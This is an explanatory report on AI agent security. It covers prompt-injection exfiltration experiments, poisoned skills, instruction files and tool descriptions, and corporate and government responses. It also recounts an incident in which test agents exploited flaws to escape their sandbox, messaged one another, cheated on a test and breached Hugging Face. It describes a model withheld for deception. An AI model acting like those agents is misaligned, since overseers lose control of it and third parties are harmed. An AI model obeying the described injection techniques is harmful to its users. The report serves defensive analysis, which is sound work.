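OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a defense against attacks like EchoLeak, which need a web address with private data written into it. An address that was already public independently of the user's conversation is much less likely to contain anything from that conversation. OpenAI therefore keeps an index of public addresses, compiled by a program that browses the web without access to any user's conversations or accounts. ChatGPT can load addresses in the index automatically. For other addresses, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

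OpenAI doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. It also says a strict list would produce so many warnings that people might start clicking through them.

Safe Url protects only against data leaking through an address. The page may still contain lies or hostile instructions, and the agent may act on them in other ways.

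Johann Rehberger, who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023, calls the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. He points out in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that an agent can still reveal small amounts of information through the public pages it chooses to open. For example, an attacker can learn whether the user is married by getting the agent to open one public page if they are and another if they aren't. Rehberger suggests preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session, which would make longer messages harder to send.

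He also worries that some OpenAI products may not use the check. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023 but left it out of some places, including its Mac and iPhone apps. The 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory sent conversations out through an invisible image in the Mac app, the kind of leak the check was meant to prevent. OpenAI now applies Safe Url to its Atlas browser and Deep Research tool as well.

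### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay measured how often a hostile web page could make an agent send out a secret. They put a secret key in the context window of qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model. The user always asked for a summary of a page. The harness loaded the page automatically, and the page contained an instruction to send the key to an outside address before answering.

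The researchers tried the instruction in four parts of the page, with and without a redirect, and asked for the key either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. It did so in 238 of the 240 runs with a request for the whole key and in 185 of the 240 with a request for pieces. It did not contact the server in any of the 120 runs with harmless pages.

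In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary looked normal. Someone who judged the agent only by its answers would have missed nearly all of them.

The team then tested defences against one version of the attack, again with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| A warning in the operator's instructions | 20 |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 30 |
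| Both the warning and the tags | 17 |
| A list of allowed sites | 0 |

With the list of allowed sites, the model was fooled in every run and the agent tried to send the key, but every attempt failed. The defense was almost certain to work in this test because the researchers chose an attacker's site that was clearly not on the list. They acknowledge that a real attacker could use a compromised site that is on it.

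Two filters that looked for secrets in outgoing requests also stopped every leak, but those results are hard to interpret. Such a filter acts after the agent has decided to send something, so it should not change how often the agent tries. Yet attempts fell from 100% of runs to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other. For splitting the key into pieces, the paper reports sensitive data in the first request in 26% of runs but in the first three requests in only 16%, which is impossible under its own definition.

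The 88% is not an estimate for current products, because Lan and colleagues tested only one small model and deliberately made the test easy for the attacker. They gave the model minimal instructions, spelled out how to call the tools and left the secret in plain view. They suggest that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the leading models' results in 2026 indicate the opposite.

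The experiment also shows the limits of a sandbox when an agent's job includes visiting websites. The web tool worked as designed throughout, but the system could not distinguish requests that came from the user's wishes from those that came from the attacker's.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. No outside attacker directed them. The agents' sandboxes were supposed to have no internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from an internal OpenAI service that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service. They got online through it and used it to leave messages for agents in other runs.

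The agents reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service, as well as Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Dubach (2026) writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions over five days. The agents reached five customer datasets and some internal credentials, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that went out to users.

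The agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but Axios reports that the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but by 8 July the agents had restored their internet access and their means of communication. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, after another alert.

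*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three principles that failed:

- **Complete mediation.** OpenAI restricted the agents' direct connections, but the package service could make unauthorised requests for them.
- **Secure information flow.** Agents in separate runs could write to and read from the same service.
- **Least privilege.** Access meant for fetching packages let the agents contact the wider internet.

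The paper attributes such incidents to poor implementation of the principles and argues that they do not show containment cannot work. Some people disagree, and expect isolation to fail as models improve because a sufficiently capable agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. The paper argues that explicit rules have an advantage over a model's good behaviour because engineers can inspect them and tighten them without reopening gaps they have already closed. But it concedes that such a boundary is difficult to build and test, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

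The paper's reply is convincing about what went wrong in July but less reassuring about the next incident. It is easier to identify the broken principle after an incident than to find the flaw beforehand, and OpenAI did not know about the flaws in this sandbox even though it had tested and validated it.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and concludes that isolation, monitoring and better-behaved models are all necessary. It is redesigning its networks so that a single compromised service does not give agents access to the internet. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in tests where they use tools. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate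 may be generous, because OpenAI has used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, as the one in June showed.

Designers can reduce the risk by keeping complicated services out of an agent's reach while it works. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex's cloud version installs the necessary software with the network on, then removes any passwords and keys and goes offline before the agent starts. This works only if someone knows in advance what the task will need.

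### What isolation costs

An agent without network access or credentials can still fix a bug in a copy of a program or summarise a folder of documents, but it cannot book a restaurant or answer email.

Even programming tools can fail in a sandbox. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most programs that connect to databases, because they do not use the proxy. Anthropic lets users run such tools outside the sandbox, but each one then has the user's full access. If an exempt command runs a script from the project folder, the agent may be able to rewrite the script first. A developer who adds an exception whenever something fails can end up with a sandbox that protects very little.

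Isolated industrial computers had the same difficulty, since Stuxnet reached Natanz on a USB stick that someone carried in. An agent needs to exchange data with the outside more constantly. The mail assistant has to read strangers' messages and write to people outside the company all day. A sandbox can protect the rest of the user's computer from the assistant, but it won't stop a damaging email to a permitted address.

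## Skills, plugins and instruction files from unknown sources

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but users also choose what to put inside it. They install add-ons that teach the agent a new task or connect it to another service, often without knowing anything about who wrote them. Of everything an agent reads, these add-ons are the most like a found USB stick, because someone chooses to install them and expects the agent to follow their instructions.

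### What people attach to an agent

Add-ons differ in how much they can do without the model's involvement:

- **A skill** is built around a text file called SKILL.md, which holds a short description followed by the instructions, and may come with scripts.
- **A connector** is usually an MCP server. It sends a written description of each tool it offers, and the harness puts these descriptions in the context window.
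- **A plugin** can go further. In Claude Code and some other agents it can register code that runs when the harness starts, as CommonsWare's *Coding Agents and Developer Security* (2026) points out, so the code may run before the model has read anything.
- **An instruction file** such as AGENTS.md holds a project's standing instructions, for example how to run its tests. Codex, Cursor and other coding agents read it from the folder where they start. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it also reads AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*.

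A skill can bypass MCP by telling the agent to type a command or run a script from the skill's own folder, and a company that checks only MCP calls will miss both. Some people assume that MCP makes skills safe because it gives the harness a structured place to ask for the user's consent. Meller (2026), in *From magic to malware*, calls this a dangerous misconception.

Most scanners for prompt injection look for instructions in what should be data. That test doesn't work for a skill, which consists of instructions. A scanner would have to judge whether the instructions are harmful, and "install this package first" may be safe or harmful depending on the package. Training a model to rank its sources doesn't help much either, since the user installed the skill and the model has good reason to treat it as part of what the user wants.

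Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking* notes that the AGENTS.md specification has no security model and no boundary between documentation and privileged instructions. In the company's demonstration, a developer opens a project with an AGENTS.md file that looks like workflow notes, then asks Copilot a routine question. Copilot then emails internal project data to an outside address.

### OpenClaw and its marketplace

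The engineer Peter Steinberger released an open-source agent called Clawdbot in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram, and starts tasks it predicts the user wants done. In late January 2026 Steinberger renamed it Moltbot at the request of Anthropic, whose Claude has a name similar to the original, and it soon became OpenClaw. It had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub by then, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

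OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, showed each skill's download count, which users could easily take as a sign of safety. Jamieson O'Reilly, the penetration tester who had found OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, published a harmless skill called "What Would Elon Do" that displayed a message. He then wrote a script that added 4,000 downloads to its count.

Real attackers were already using ClawHub. At the start of February, Meller looked at its most downloaded skill, which was for using Twitter. The skill's instructions began with a "required dependency" and a link to a page with a command to run. The command unpacked a hidden script that fetched a second script, which downloaded a program and removed the mark that makes macOS check new software. The program was an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords, browser sessions and developers' keys. Even an accurate download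 count would only have measured how many people had taken the skill, and most of them had probably relied on the count too.

Security companies then published very different figures for the marketplace. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) gives two counts of malicious skills, and Unit 42 later summarised Bitdefender's count. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports a count from the security company Snyk, and VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports one from VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware.

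| Who counted | When (2026) | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious (12%) |
| Bitdefender | Early February | Skills from the first weeks | About 17% malicious |
| Snyk | By 6 February | 3,984 | 283 exposed keys or passwords (7.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Early February | More than 3,016 | "Hundreds" with malicious characteristics, which included insecure code |
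| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 malicious (under 8%) |

Most of the disagreement comes from dates and definitions. The number of malicious skills more than doubled between Koi's two counts, but their share fell because ClawHub nearly quadrupled in size. Bitdefender's higher share describes only the skills it analysed. Snyk measured something other than malice, since a skill that puts a password in the context window may just have a careless author. VirusTotal's "hundreds" includes skills from both careless authors and criminals.

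These figures don't measure how many attackers there were, because a few people can fill a marketplace if publishing is free. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 335 of the 341 skills in Koi's first count appeared to belong to one campaign. Unit 42 describes an account that put the same malware into most of the skills it published.

### What the scanners missed

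OpenClaw announced on 7 February that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. According to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, the system calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the skill's files, and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If it finds no match, it uploads the whole skill for analysis, partly by an AI tool that examines what the skill does. OpenClaw also rescans all active skills every day, in case a threat has been discovered since the last scan. IT Digest reports that OpenClaw warned users the scanning "won't catch everything".

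Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May, when its main protection was two scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan. It found five malicious skills still available, which had got past this protection in quite different ways.

Two skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for share traders. Much like the Twitter skill, both had a "prerequisite" that sent the agent to a page with a command to run. More than 300 skills in the February campaign had followed this pattern, yet ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the two and gave no verdict on the other.

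A skill called omnicogg carried malware from the early campaigns in a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler to get past scanners, many of which skip very large files. The security company JFrog described it publicly in March, but anyone could still download the skill in mid-May.

The last two exploited the agent's ordinary work. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and use the publisher's referral links. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator would buy a new token at the lowest price before passing any to the agents, and could sell at a profit once their activity made the token look popular.

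A better scanner would probably have caught the first three. It might also have caught money-radar, because the publisher's website had appeared in earlier attacks. But the instruction to recommend particular products would look much the same in a legitimate skill, and checking for malware signatures can't separate good financial advice from bad.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them, and announced in June that NVIDIA would help with the screening. Cleaning up one marketplace doesn't protect people who get add-ons elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) reports that the company Island Technology found thousands of malicious GitHub projects posing as skills and MCP servers.

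### Honest instructions that go bad

An instruction can also become dangerous even if its author meant no harm. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file, a short guide to the site for AI models, in a format Jeremy Howard proposed in 2024. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in only a few. Outdated directions may be the bigger problem.

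Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that researchers at an Israeli startup checked 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. They found 8,265 llms.txt files, including a longer variant, llms-full.txt, that many sites also publish. One file on each of 120 sites, just under 2% of the total, referred to at least one software package or web domain that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible reasons, including copying errors, renamed packages and documentation that an AI had made up.

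Anyone could register those names, so the researchers took a handful of them and uploaded packages that contacted their server when they ran. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, followed by a few dozen more from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and the records showed that Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, were involved.

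We can't tell from the study how often agents that read such a file install the package, because nobody knows how many read it without doing so. The study does show that the whole chain works on real corporate networks without any hostile text. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says agents treat suppliers' documentation as "ground truth", and so do the people supervising them. A scanner that read the llms.txt file would have found a normal installation command on the supplier's own website. To detect the problem, it would have had to check who owned the package.

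### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security found an AGENTS.md instruction file that nobody admitted to installing. *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a known malicious package. Someone had started the agent in the Downloads folder, and it was following the AGENTS.md file there.

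Forever Security could not establish how the file got there, but it showed that a web page can save a file to that folder without a click and choose the file's name and contents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) reports that in tests by the news site BleepingComputer, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and showed a notification, while Brave asked first. The attack then needs someone to start an agent in the folder, perhaps to tidy it up or to work on something they have just downloaded.

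An agent looks for AGENTS.md when it starts and follows whatever is in it, much as AutoRun did with Autorun.inf. Operating systems now block programs from the internet until the user approves them, but those protections do not cover text files.

Forever Security ran the attacker's AGENTS.md file in an isolated virtual machine. The 13-kilobyte file looked like engineering guidelines, with the harmful part near the end. When someone opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, Codex first added a supposed "project tools" connector to its own settings. The command for starting that connector installed the malicious package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so the command would run again in every later session, in any folder. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not remove the command.

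The attack described in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) worked on Codex in more than 90% of attempts, most of which replaced the malicious package with a harmless one that opened a calculator. Markovic explains that the planted document's length and dull tone helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, with instructions to send its traffic through what appeared to be a company's internal gateway. Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts, and then sent its requests to the researchers' server with the user's login token attached.

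Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in alarming people. These success rates also apply to two particular files. By the company's own count, about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* reports that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there on customers' machines. The share may be different at other companies, but the habit is evidently not rare.

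The researchers conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. Microsoft also regarded AutoRun as working as designed, but eventually changed the default. Codex already follows an AGENTS.md only in folders it trusts, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there, and that trust extends to files that arrive later. A harness could ask the user about each instruction file it has not read before, or ignore all instruction files in Downloads, where few people would miss the feature.

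An agent can also write a stranger's text into its own instruction file. OpenClaw keeps a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md and works through it every 30 minutes to four hours. Early in 2026, many users added an item telling their agents to read and answer the latest posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. More than 1.5 million agents registered there in less than a week, according to Krebs on Security. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* warns that an agent could copy a malicious post into its checklist. The agent would then treat the post as an instruction from its owner every time it worked through the list.

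### Hidden descriptions and later changes

An attacker can also put instructions in a connector's tool descriptions. For example, the description of a currency conversion tool could include an instruction to open the file where the user keeps passwords before each conversion and copy its contents into a field called "notes". If the model complies, the user sees a correct conversion while the passwords go to whoever runs the connector.

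In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described an attack it called tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains malicious instructions for the model. The attack can work even if the agent never uses the poisoned tool, because the description stays in the context window for as long as the connector is on. The description could tell the model to add a hidden recipient whenever it sends mail with a different tool. A filter can't just remove everything that looks like an instruction, because legitimate descriptions also tell the model when and how to use a tool. Many users approve a connector after seeing only its name and a short summary.

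The connector also sends its descriptions again when the agent reconnects, so it can supply a harmless one when someone approves it and a different one a week later. The change can go undetected unless the harness compares the two.

A skill's behavior can similarly change without changes to its files. The publisher of money-radar could change what the agent recommended by editing the list on the website. In the February campaign, attackers kept their commands on public text-sharing sites so they could replace the malware without changing the published skill. Some skills also set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attackers' server after the user had removed the skill.

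Mozilla's 0DIN team demonstrated the same weakness in June 2026 with a GitHub project that contained no obvious malicious code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes how routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch a command from DNS, the internet's system for looking up site names, and run it, which gave the attacker remote control of the developer's machine. Reading every file in the project beforehand would not have revealed the command.

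### How much vetting helps

A company can allow only add-ons from an approved list. This would have kept out nearly everything in the ClawHub campaigns, since few companies would have approved a new skill from an unknown account. But a USB stick can get past an approved list by reporting the identity of an approved stick, and an add-on can get past a list that records only names in a similar way. In the llms.txt study, respectable companies recommended package names that anyone could claim. An approved list also tends to miss instruction files, which arrive with the projects developers download.

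A digital signature protects against impersonation by showing that the holder of a particular key approved these exact files and that nobody has altered them since. The llms.txt format has no provision for signatures, and webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) examined the files of 110 hosting-industry sites and found none that were signed.

Signatures would not have helped in the llms.txt study, though. The files did come from the companies whose websites hosted them. The researchers had properly registered the missing packages, so they could have signed those too.

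A genuine publisher can also send out something harmful. In January 2026 an attacker targeted Cline, an AI coding assistant, by opening an issue on its GitHub project with an instruction hidden in the title. Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming issues without properly checking whether titles were hostile. The attacker then exploited several other flaws to get a malicious package into an official update. Krebs on Security reports that this led to OpenClaw being installed with full access on thousands of systems without their owners' consent. A signature on that update would have been valid. O'Reilly makes the same point about publishers with a long record of good work, since whoever takes over such an account inherits its reputation, downloads and stars.

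Pinning the version protects better against later changes. The company records the hash of each file it approved, and the harness loads only files that match. If the company also records the hash of every tool description, the harness can detect changes to those too. But hashes cover only what the company has a copy of. When a connector runs on its publisher's computers, the publisher can change what the tools do without changing their descriptions. A skill with unchanged files can also fetch new instructions from a website. Pinning therefore works best in a sandbox that limits which sites the agent can contact. It also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review each update promptly.

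All of this depends on the original review. Unit 42 recommends reading an add-on's source files line by line, which is reasonable for a short skill, but the file in the Downloads folder was about as long as 2,000 words of ordinary prose, and almost all of it was innocuous. *Coding Agents and Developer Security* was written by a professional software developer who doubts he could work out exactly what an unfamiliar piece of Python does. Reviewers may also pay these files too little attention. Tenable notes that agents' configuration files get through aggressive code reviews because the reviewers concentrate on what the product does.

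It probably helps to look for suspicious actions instead of suspicious wording. A skill for posting on Twitter should not need a separate program from a text-sharing site, and engineering guidelines should not change the agent's settings. The Downloads file also contained an instruction for Codex to start a second session with its sandbox and approval requests switched off, which should fail any review. Meller suggests that marketplaces search for one-line installation commands, encoded text, password-protected archives and attempts to remove macOS's download mark.

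A review also has to cover the version of the file that the agent will read. NVIDIA's security testers found that a malicious package in a project could inject instructions into Codex through AGENTS.md. The attacker could already run some code on the machine, so the flaw mattered less than it might seem. But a developer who had checked AGENTS.md before installing the project's packages would have missed the injected instructions.

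Since reviewers will miss some attacks, Irregular proposes that each add-on come with a manifest listing the access it needs. A weather skill's manifest would include access to one weather service but no permission to write files, and the platform would block anything else. This application of least privilege would have stopped the Twitter skill from installing an infostealer, provided the platform rejected manifests with excessive permissions.

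Manifests are easier to enforce for connectors than for skills. A local connector runs as a separate program, so the operating system can identify its requests. A skill is only text in the context window, so when the model requests to open a file, the harness cannot determine whether a skill prompted the request. Running each skill in its own session with only that skill's permissions avoids this problem, but it rules out tasks that need several skills at once.

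A manifest would have given little protection against money-radar, because it needed its publisher's website to do the job it advertised. A user who wanted impartial advice about brokers would have had to find out how the publisher made money.

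## Company rules, government guidance and human approval

Organisations have to decide whether staff may use an agent, who reviews its add-ons, and which of its actions need a person's approval. Their decisions have varied widely since late 2025, and several organisations have banned one agent while adopting another.

### Bans on AI browsers and OpenClaw

In December 2025, analysts at the research company Gartner wrote that companies' heads of security "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. AI browsers are web browsers with a built-in agent, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas.

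Prompt injection was only one of Gartner's reasons for advising companies to block AI browsers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists several that involve no attacker. An agent might book the wrong flight, the browser might send company data to an AI provider's servers, and employees might tell the browser to complete their security training for them. Gartner expected agents to keep making mistakes, so it thought cautious organisations might need to keep the block longer.

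In early February 2026, the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told their staff not to use OpenClaw at work. Security companies were finding hundreds of malicious skills on its marketplace at the time. Kakao said it was banning the tool from its internal network and work devices to protect its information. Financial News (2026) described these as the first formal bans on a particular AI tool by Korean companies since the restrictions on the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier. Asia Business Daily also found users who thought OpenClaw very useful.

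Meta also banned OpenClaw, fearing privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026). An AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence of Meta's reasons. Seven months later, Meta launched Muse, which can also act in its users' accounts, so the company evidently did not object to personal agents in general.

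In March, Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several of them had to tell their superiors about existing installations so that these could be checked for security and possibly removed. The ban extended to some employees' personal phones on the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

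The Chinese government did not try to stop anyone else from using OpenClaw. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published guidelines for using it securely, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, and the central bank separately warned about AI in finance. By April, many ordinary people in China were using OpenClaw and cloud companies were embracing it, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026).

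### What happened after the bans

Naver's ban did not cover all agents. By June it had given Claude Code to its entire engineering unit. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic opens a Seoul office as Claude spreads through Korean giants* (2026) calls this the largest deployment by any company in Asia. Claude Code can also run commands and change files, but Naver could buy it from a company that offers a contract and a support desk. The IT services company LG CNS is introducing Claude to thousands of employees in phases, according to Edaily. Anthropic presented these customers at the opening of its Seoul office, so they are its success stories and not a sample of Korean companies.

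Kakao has partly changed its position on OpenClaw. Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw* reports that developers can now connect OpenClaw to PlayMCP, Kakao's platform for MCP servers, which gives access to services such as its calendar and maps. This does not mean Kakao's staff may run OpenClaw at work.

OpenClaw's developers responded to the bans with a business version in the autumn. Monitor's *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026), a Slovenian report, blames very weak default settings for much of the original's bad reputation with IT departments. Gartner had similarly complained that AI browsers' default settings favoured convenience over security.

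Some security professionals doubted from the start that bans would work. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls Gartner's advice futile because the technology is already in every part of the enterprise. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser instead.

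Personal agents have made bans harder to enforce. An employee can connect one to a work mailbox by clicking a consent button, and the agent may then run on its maker's servers, where a ban on installing software has no effect. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), which summarises an article from The Hacker News, lists other routes, including access keys and passwords saved in a browser that the agent controls. An administrator can often require approval before an outside app connects to company accounts, but this does little if the employee gives the agent a password. Similarly, blocking USB storage may not stop a stick that registers as a keyboard.

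A website can also block an agent, even if the user's employer allows it. According to the same summary, Amazon blocked Muse because it did not identify itself as a bot.

These objections are stronger against a permanent ban than a temporary one. The Pentagon's ban on USB sticks lasted about 15 months and ended with a list of conditions for using them. A ban on an agent with poor default settings can likewise give a company time to choose a safer one. If the company doesn't choose one, staff who find agents useful have a reason to connect their own.

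### A model that OpenAI held back

A developer can also withhold a model from everyone. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

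An agent that exceeds its task is dangerous even if no stranger sends it a message, so this decision reflects distrust of the model from the start. Customers could not easily have made the decision themselves, because they would not have seen the tests before the release. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

By holding back one model, OpenAI showed that it was willing to act on a bad result, but the tests might still miss other models with the same fault.

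### What the official guidance recommends

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint advice on AI agents, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the same day. The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), is addressed to government, critical infrastructure and industry. Its recommendations are not binding.

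The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since the organisation may be able to simplify or drop it.

Few widely used agents would meet this standard. The mail assistant would fail because an ordinary inbox contains sensitive information, and the assistant that pays supplier invoices would fail too. Products such as Muse and Dots are useful largely because people connect them to private accounts.

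The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, published its own brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), on 3 June. The brief covers many of the same topics but contains fewer firm requirements.

| Subject | The six agencies | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only | No such limit; whoever deploys the agent weighs security against usefulness |
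| Inventory | A registry of approved agents, with access refused to any agent or key not on it | Directories of vetted tools, but no registry of agents |
| Identity | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent | An open research question |
| Logging | Comprehensive logs, including the agent's reasoning | Audit logs "where appropriate", and monitoring that protects users' privacy |
| Incident response | Written and tested procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromise | Logs that help investigators |
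| Human approval | Required before high-impact actions | Recommended for high-stakes or irreversible actions, with a warning about people clicking through |

The agencies recommend regularly comparing the registry of agents with the agents actually running, and tying each entry to an authorised role. A company would then know which systems its invoice assistant may use, and would notice if a second, unapproved assistant was running under the same key.

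**Separate identities.** The agencies want each agent to have its own keys or certificates and to prove its identity again before each privileged request. The Forum points out that existing identity systems are designed for software that behaves predictably and acts for a single party. A company can give an agent its own key today, but the key does not show whether the agent is following its user's request or instructions in a stranger's email. The task-limited tokens that OpenAI recommends record who asked for the work, but not what the agent has read since.

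**Logging.** A log of an agent's actions may not be enough. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. In the log, these actions look like a trusted agent's usual work, so nobody notices for some time. The agencies therefore recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, so that an investigator could trace a strange payment back to the tool or message that caused it.

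In another scenario, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security update on every computer and also to clean up the firewall logs. The employee is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent has broad write access and does both. To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

They admit that full logs of an agent's work are large, repetitive and hard to search. The logs also contain copies of the private messages the agent has read, so the Forum's concern about privacy should be taken seriously. A hospital or power company can probably justify recording everything its agents do, but such recording is harder to justify for a personal assistant that handles someone's family correspondence.

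**Incident response.** The agencies recommend planning for a compromise. An organisation should be able to roll an agent back to an earlier version that behaved well, and its systems should automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent does something unexpected. Automatic restriction would have been valuable at OpenAI in June, when staff saw an alert about the agents but let the evaluation continue. The agents later broke into Hugging Face.

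The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before an action with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. Requiring agreement would help if the agents made independent mistakes, but agents that run on the same model and read the same hostile document may well all follow its instructions.

NIST has mostly been gathering information and proposing work. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for information about securing agents, and the Forum's brief draws on Anthropic's reply. In February a NIST centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents. None of these documents sets requirements, so an organisation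 that wants specific instructions today will find more in the agencies' guidance.

### When an injection counts as a vulnerability

Organisations depend on suppliers to fix flaws, but suppliers do not accept every successful injection as a flaw. A supplier that accepts a report usually issues a fix and often a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that security teams use to decide what to update. Customers may never hear about a report that the supplier rejects.

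Microsoft publishes the criteria it uses to rate the severity of vulnerabilities in AI systems. A prompt injection is rated critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to important. Getting an assistant to reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, does not count as a vulnerability.

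TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection security flaws or AI limitations* describes four problems in Copilot that the engineer John Russell reported and Microsoft rejected. Direct and indirect injections could expose the system prompt. Russell could also get forbidden file types past the upload restrictions by encoding them as plain text, and run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses. Microsoft replied that none of this crossed a defined security boundary, and that the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave no access to anyone else's data.

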